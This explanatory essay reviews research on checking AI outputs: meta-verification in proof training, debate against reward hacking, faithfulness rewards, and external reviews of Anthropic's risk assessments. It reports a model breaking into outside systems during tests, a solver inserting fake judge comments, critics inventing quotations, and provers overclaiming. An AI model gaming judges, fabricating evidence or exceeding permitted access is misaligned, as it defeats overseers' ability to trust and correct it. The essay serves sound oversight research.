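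Of the 85 claims this checker certified, human labellers traced 78 to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. Its approval is therefore good evidence that a claim is correctly attributed, but claims it doesn't certify should only be sent to a person for review. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the correctly attributed claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

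The low pass rate in the original benchmark is also partly due to the judge. When the researchers had a different model regrade 30 submissions, using a different software setup, it passed twice as many as the original judge had.

### When a search finds nothing

A clean search result, like an approval, leaves open whether the check would have caught a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan, which relied on a search by AI agents, missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found that set while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates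 AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first screened them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four known incidents served the same purpose as planted errors, and the search found all of them, which is a good sign. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four had also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so the result is weaker evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

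### Would a higher risk have changed the rating?

The same question applies when a company assesses its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers, among other dangers, catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It rates the overall risk as low, based on a chain of claims that includes that the models probably can't do much in secret and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely.

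METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

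In doubting the methods, they come close to saying that part of the assessment could be an empty check. The verdict may well be right, but this part of the evidence might have looked similar if the models had been more dangerous. The argument from limited capabilities is better here, since a more capable model would normally do better on capability tests. That argument fails if a model hides its abilities, which Anthropic lists among the limits of its analysis, and it will weaken as models improve.

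The rating can change, however. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the misalignment rating was "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after discovering a gap in its automated filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. These changes show that Anthropic will raise a rating when it learns of a problem, but not how reliably it learns of problems.

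METR's review was itself a limited check, which Jurkovic and colleagues describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Still, when a company can veto a review, readers can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher one.

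METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk of AI automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of the February report but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR disputed important parts of Anthropic's case both times, so its reasons are more informative than its agreement with the overall conclusions.

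METR had much more access to private data for the November review. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that readers cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect information that could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and whether they depended on the removed material, but outsiders must trust its judgment on evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

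### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, a weakness of human review. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable these overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. High-risk systems include some that authorities use in asylum cases and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

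Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The duty concerning awareness of automation bias falls only on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division doesn't match the causes of the bias. A provider controls the design of the screen, but the bias also depends on the reviewer's motivation and working conditions, which are largely up to the deployer.

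Awareness of automation bias is also a weak standard. A third of the practitioners in the permission survey knew they had become less careful, but knowing this had not prevented it. A provider could explain the bias to every overseer without making them any better at finding errors.

The duty is also hard to enforce. Proving that an overseer relied too much on a system requires establishing what an unbiased decision would have been, which Laux and Ruschemeier think will often be difficult or impossible. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Such standards could recommend testing overseers on cases with known answers, which would measure how many errors they catch rather than whether they know they might miss some.

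## Training experiments that reward finding real errors

Developers can use cases with known answers to train an AI checker as well as test it, rewarding the checker whenever its verdict is right. But a checker can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If the third step of a proof is wrong, a checker that rejects the proof because of an imaginary mistake in the fifth step gets the same reward as one that finds the real error.

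In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) identified this flaw while training a model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to write and check mathematical proofs. They needed a trained verifier because a proof often has no final answer that a program could compare with the correct one. Models that had learned only from final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical errors.

### Rewarding the right reasons

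The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematical experts had already scored the training proofs. At first, the verifier's reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|,

provided that its response followed the required format. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof that deserved 0 would get a reward of 0.5.

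A verifier can earn a substantial reward under this formula without checking anything. If a third of the proofs deserve each score, a verifier that gives every proof 0.5 earns 1 on a third of them and 0.5 on the rest, or 0.67 on average. The formula also doesn't penalize a verifier for inventing faults, as long as its score is right.

The remedy is meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults a verifier reports exist and justify its score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's reviews on this question, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and changed the verifier's reward to

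format × score reward × meta-verifier's grade,

where the format term is 1 or 0. A verifier that correctly gives a proof 0 but invents every fault now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, whereas before it would have earned 1.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. The reasons it gave had therefore become more reliable, which matters to anyone who uses a review to repair a proof, since an invented fault can lead them to change a correct step.

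### Who checks the meta-verifier?

The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 is weaker evidence of better reviews than it appears, because the meta-verifier also assigned these grades. Training had rewarded the verifier for earning high grades from the meta-verifier, so we would expect the grades to rise whether or not the reviews improved. Expert grades from before and after training would have been better evidence, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

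There is a good argument that a meta-verifier can be reliable, because checking a specific claim, such as "step five divides by zero", is easier than searching a whole proof for an unknown error. But since it only checks the verifier's claims, it can catch a report of an error that doesn't exist but can't find a real error that the verifier never mentioned.

The limit became more important when Shao and colleagues began labelling new proofs automatically. For each proof, the verifier writes several independent reviews, and the meta-verifier checks those that report faults. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reviews with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no review reports a valid fault, the proof gets a 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

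In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say quality checks showed good agreement with experts but give no figures. If every review missed an error in a proof, that proof would enter the next round of training labelled as correct, and the new verifier would learn to accept the error.

Human experts checked the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The whole procedure therefore worked on hard problems, but these results don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

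### Rewarding a prover for admitting its errors

Shao and colleagues also wanted the model that writes proofs to judge its own work honestly. When they asked it to write a proof and review it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it give its own proof a score, and used the reward

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × meta-verification grade.

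The verifier supplies the proof's score and also grades the prover's self-review. The accuracy term uses the same distance formula as before.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward, if the self-review gets full marks where possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gets some reward for admitting that a proof has failed, none for falsely claiming success, and far more for a correct proof, so it has no reason to write bad proofs just to confess to them.

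However, the formula gives the prover less reason to express doubt. Suppose the prover thinks its proof has a probability p of being completely right and is otherwise worthless. If its self-reviews get full marks whenever the score it gives itself is right, claiming success earns p on average, and admitting failure earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p). Claiming success earns more whenever p is above 50%. A prover that is 60% sure should give itself a 1, which earns 0.60 on average, rather than a 0, which earns about 0.55. A self-assigned 1 may therefore mean only that the prover thinks its proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

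The reward also defines honesty as agreement with the verifier, so if the verifier misses an error, the prover gets full reward for missing it too.

### Giving the meta-verifier an answer key

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem of checking the meta-verifier by giving it an expert's analysis of each proof. They collected 888 AI-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts decided whether each proof was valid and, if not, where the first fatal error was. The meta-verifier only has to compare a model's review with this analysis, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

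In their tests, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs. It rejected only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Across 11 models, requiring a matching explanation lowered the score by an average of 12 percentage points.

Kong and colleagues then trained a verifier from Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and tested it on 94 held-out proofs. They made changes one at a time, keeping each one. The figures below measure only whether the verdict was right.

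| Verifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 27.7 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 67.3% | 34.5% | 32.8 |
| Rewarded for the explanation too | 72.1% | 33.9% | 38.2 |
| With more expert-labelled hard proofs | 79.8% | 43.2% | 36.6 |
| With more correct proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% | 58.4 |
| With eight passes that must all accept | 85.0% | 20.6% | 64.4 |
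| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 80.0% | 36.8% | 43.2 |

Rewarding the explanation also improved the verdicts, unlike in DeepSeekMath-V2. The gain of about 5 points is only a few proofs in a test this small. But the reward probably helped, because a verifier that has to explain an error can't rely on a general impression that the proof is suspicious.

Adding about 1,200 correct proofs produced a much larger gain. Most of the difficult proofs in the training data had been wrong, so the verifier could do well by rejecting anything doubtful. The theory section describes the opposite problem, in which a checker learns to approve everything because errors are rare. To get convincing correct proofs, Kong and colleagues had models repair their wrong ones using the experts' suggestions, then kept the repairs that stronger models accepted. Training data with planted errors should likewise include good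 work that is equally hard to judge.

The trained verifier beat GPT-5.5 on this test despite being a much weaker mathematician. This is encouraging for oversight, where the checker will often be weaker than the model it checks. The verifier had not seen the 94 proofs before, but it may have seen the problems, which could have given it an advantage it would lack on unfamiliar ones.

### Replacing the meta-verifier with a rule

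For images, an explanation can be simple enough for a program to grade. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained models to decide whether an image matches its description and, if it doesn't, to draw a box around the fault (*OmniVerifier-M1*, 2026). The reward for the box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For example, two boxes of the same size that overlap by half share half a box out of a total of one and a half, so the reward is 1/3. A model can't raise this reward by drawing a box around the whole image, because that also raises the total area.

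Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with written explanations graded by a small language model. The starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0.654 on a benchmark of image checking. Training with boxes raised the score to 0.671, and training with written explanations raised it to 0.670. Accuracy was therefore nearly the same, although they summarise the result as boxes beating text. The advantage of boxes was speed, since each training step took about a fifth less time.

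They also question Shao and colleagues' decision to multiply the rewards. When the reward for an explanation counts only if the verdict is right, a model that misjudges half of the faulty images learns nothing about locating faults from that half. So they split the training into two exercises, one in which the model judges images and one in which it locates the fault in images that have one. This raised the score to 0.680, but it weakened the link between verdict and reason, because a right verdict now earns the full reward in the first exercise even if the model cannot locate the fault.

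These gains are small, and the reported scores include no Qwen model trained on verdicts alone, so some of the improvement may come from practice at judging images. A box also shows only where the model detects a problem, so it could be in the right place even if the model has misidentified the problem.

### Accepting only when every pass agrees

Kong and colleagues' final version checks each proof in eight separate passes and accepts it only if every pass does. This helps if different passes catch different errors. Suppose each pass accepts a wrong proof half the time and a right one 98% of the time. If the passes were independent, all eight would accept a wrong proof with probability 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, and a right one with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. Acceptance by one pass would multiply the odds that a proof is right by about 2, and acceptance by all eight would multiply them by about 218.

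The real passes were far from independent. One pass accepted 23% of wrong proofs and 81.4% of right ones. If the passes had been independent, all eight would have accepted fewer than one wrong proof in 100,000, but only 19% of the right ones. In fact, the passes unanimously accepted 15% of wrong proofs and 79.4% of right ones. Unanimous approval multiplied the odds that a proof was right by 5.3, compared with 3.5 for approval by a single pass. This gain is useful, but far smaller than independent passes would give.

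Shared blind spots would produce numbers like these. Suppose 15% of the wrong proofs contain an error that no pass can detect, and each pass accepts about 9% of the other wrong proofs. One pass would then accept about 23% of all wrong proofs, and eight passes would unanimously accept about 15%. Running 800 passes would not lower that figure. But the correlation between passes also has a benefit, because it is why so many right proofs survive all eight.

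Shao and colleagues used up to 64 verifier passes per proof to solve the hardest competition problems. Their system kept revising its proofs for 16 rounds or until one passed every time. This kind of search favors any proof in which the verifier finds no errors, and that can include wrong proofs whose errors it can't detect. The experts' check of the final proofs was therefore essential. If the same search were used on an open problem, 64 approvals would be a reason to show the proof to another kind of checker.

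### Training with an opponent

Debate offers another way to stop a model from exploiting its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) test it at Google DeepMind using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. In ordinary RLAIF, a model solves a mathematics problem and the judge decides whether its answer is right. In the debate version, a critic argues that the answer is wrong before the judge decides.

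The same model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the solver and the critic, and learns from both roles. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which does not change during training. It votes eight separate times on each answer. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The researchers know the correct answers but use them only to measure progress, so the experiment imitates a situation where nobody has an answer key.

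The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the judge by comparing its verdicts with the correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, so it directly measures how empty a check is. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily as the solver's reward rose, and the solver's accuracy eventually declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the solver stayed close to its best accuracy.

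The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The 2-point gain is small, but the stability is more valuable because, without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and might keep training long after the solver has begun to get worse.

Transcripts show that, without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. This made the judge's checking much less thorough. Its visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had retrained it.

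Part of the stability may come from slower training rather than debate. For the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Both changes would delay exploitation even if the critic had no effect. A run with no critic and the same reduced training would help separate the effects.

### How critics cheat

The critic also has a reason to mislead the judge, because it earns more whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The researchers limited criticisms to 50 to 150 words, which worked but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error.

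Even with the limit, the critic learned to complain about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Its instructions came in two versions, one to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, and the other to make the strongest case against the solver. Training produced the same behaviour with both, because the reward outweighed the instructions.

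The problem was worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The critic then regularly invented quotations from the solver or falsely accused it of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and made the solver almost as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no reply. In the earlier experiments with finished models, removing rebuttals made no measurable difference, but those critics seldom invented faults. Rebuttals may be worth including mainly when the critic is dishonest and the judge is too weak to notice on its own.

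Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made solvers more accurate but critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The two studies used different models and problems, and Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training. So it is too early to say that debate generally protects a judge.

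Several simpler remedies failed. The solver exploited the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Asking for short numbered steps, which should make checking easier, lowered accuracy. A critic that did not learn along with the solver performed similarly to or worse than no critic, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning as the solver finds new tricks.

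In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic while the solver stayed fixed. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when rewarded for giving the correct verdict itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of it. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from, so a critic that can tell right from wrong solutions doesn't necessarily make a weak judge reliable.

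### Learning from one's own disagreements

Debates among equals have no judge, so each model has to recognise which argument is better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this ability private critique in *Learning from Self-Debate*. Like *When Debate Helps*, the paper extends the urn model by letting an agent add balls for its own assessment of the arguments.

Suppose an agent's urn holds ten balls, six of them for the right answer. The agent adds five balls for its peers' answers, of which three are right on average, so the expected share of right balls stays at 60%. If it also adds five for its own critique and puts four of them on the right answer, the expected share rises to 13/20, or 65%. Liu and colleagues prove that even a steady advantage from private critique brings smaller gains each round, because each new ball changes the share less as the urn grows.

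Their training tries to create the advantage. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions. The system picks two of them and presents one as the model's own and the other as another agent's. In the better version, it picks one solution for each of the two most common answers. The model then has to find where the two solutions conflict, criticise the errors and give a final answer. The reward is +1 if that answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The model also keeps training on solving problems alone.

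The figures below show how five agents based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model revised their answers to mathematics problems after one round of debate. Each figure is a percentage of all answers, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.3% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| With self-debate | 2.2% | 9.4% | 7.2% |

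Harmful changes did not rise along with helpful ones, which suggests the agents had not just become more willing to change their minds. For the same model, debate beat a simple vote by 3.5 percentage points after self-debate training and by 0.1 after ordinary training. The advantage remained with a smaller training budget, so extra computation doesn't explain it.

However, the revisions improved even though the critiques were not very good. A language model graded the agents' critiques on four qualities, and the total rose from 3.2 to 3.7 out of 9. The score for pointing to specific steps rose by about a third, while the score for correctness rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3. As in the first version of DeepSeekMath-V2, the reward depends on the verdict and not on the reasons given for it.

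### Rewards for reasoning that affects the answer

Another approach rewards a model when its final answer depends on its reasoning, to discourage reasoning written for show. Researchers can measure this dependence by removing or corrupting steps, as in the experiments on transcripts. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried several such measures as extra rewards for right answers and found that they can backfire.

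The simplest measure is how often the model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut off at several points and it has to answer immediately. More frequent changes earn a higher reward. This is meant to encourage reasoning that the answer depends on, but a model can also raise its reward by reasoning so vaguely that its answer is partly a guess, because guesses change easily.

That seems to be what happened. Transcripts were less than a fifth as long as those produced with a reward for right answers alone. The share of steps that another model rated as informative fell from 52% to 41% with one truncation reward and to 31% with another. With these rewards, fewer than a third of the transcripts included an explicit derivation of the final answer.

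A second measure inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning and lets the model continue. The reward is higher if the mistake changes the final answer, because that would show that the model was using the altered step. But a model that notices and corrects the mistake keeps its original answer and gets a lower reward, so this training penalises the behaviour that a planted-error test is meant to find.

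After this training, 12% of transcripts showed signs of self-correction, compared with 18% after training on right answers alone. Yu and colleagues counted these signs by searching for words such as "wait" and "actually", which may accompany an empty check, so the lower share doesn't prove that the model corrected fewer errors. They also found less exploration. On a number game, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

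### Scrambling the steps

Yu and colleagues' alternative leaves every step in the transcript but changes the order. If the answer depends on a chain of reasoning, it should seem less likely after the steps are out of order. If the steps are only decoration, their order should matter little. The score is

log-probability of the answer after the original reasoning − its average log-probability after two scrambled versions.

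Where possible, each scrambled version must keep no more than about 65% of pairs of steps in their original relative order. A frozen copy of the model from before training calculates the probabilities. Among the right answers to each problem, those with higher scores get a bonus and those with lower scores get a penalty.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on two kinds of puzzle. Accuracy is for five other kinds. The last column shows how often the model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that Yu and colleagues had added and that had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

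| Training reward | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 1,331 | 20.2% |
| Right answer only | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
| Right answer and truncation | 34.2% | 350 | 4.8% |
| Right answer and inserted errors | 43.0% | 754 | 16.1% |
| Right answer and scrambling | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

The truncation reward left the model less accurate than it had been before training. Scrambling did best, but the table overstates its advantage in accuracy. When Yu and colleagues tested on 500 questions for each kind of puzzle instead of 100, scrambling's lead over the reward for right answers alone shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead was 2.0 points on the smaller test.

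The effect on hints is larger, and it also appeared under a stricter count that required the reasoning to name the source of the hint (26.0% compared with 13.3% for right answers alone). Someone who reads such a transcript is more likely to see why the model gave a wrong answer.

But the same training made the model more likely to follow misleading hints and less likely to decline questions it should not answer. Its sycophancy score was 0.218, compared with 0.139 after training on right answers alone. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning also relies more on any bad information in that reasoning. Making the answer depend on the reasoning does not make the reasoning a better check, because the model must also reject bad steps, and the scrambling score doesn't measure whether it does.

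### What the working rewards share

In the more successful experiments, the reward depended on an expert's score, locating a fault, reaching the right final answer, or the outcome of a debate with an opponent who gained from exposing mistakes. A model could not earn a high reward just by sounding careful. The training included both right and wrong work, so approving or rejecting everything was not a good strategy. Earlier attempts to teach correction had models imitate reflective transcripts without such a reward, and did little to improve the models' ability to correct themselves.

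Nearly all of this training relied on experts, annotators or answer keys for its ground truth. Shao and colleagues' automated labelling comes closest to doing without them, but it started from a verifier and a meta-verifier that had learned from experts, and it was used only on competition mathematics. Nobody has shown that it would work on research problems where experts can't easily settle disputes.

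Debate training is the only one of these methods that used no correct answers or expert labels in its main runs. The problems still had correct answers that the judge could try to work out, and the researchers used those answers to check whether their design was working. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to tasks without such answers the most critical open question. On those tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

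The little evidence on whether this training helps with other tasks is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained agents on multiple-choice questions about common sense, medicine and other subjects. The agents answered somewhat better than after ordinary training, but one round of debate improved on a simple vote by at most half a point on average. When the agents summarized news articles, debate lowered the scores, with or without the special training. These scores measure how many words a summary shares with a reference, so they may not reflect some real improvements. A better test would have experts look for factual errors in the summaries before and after debate. This would be slow and expensive, but it wouldn't require a single correct summary.
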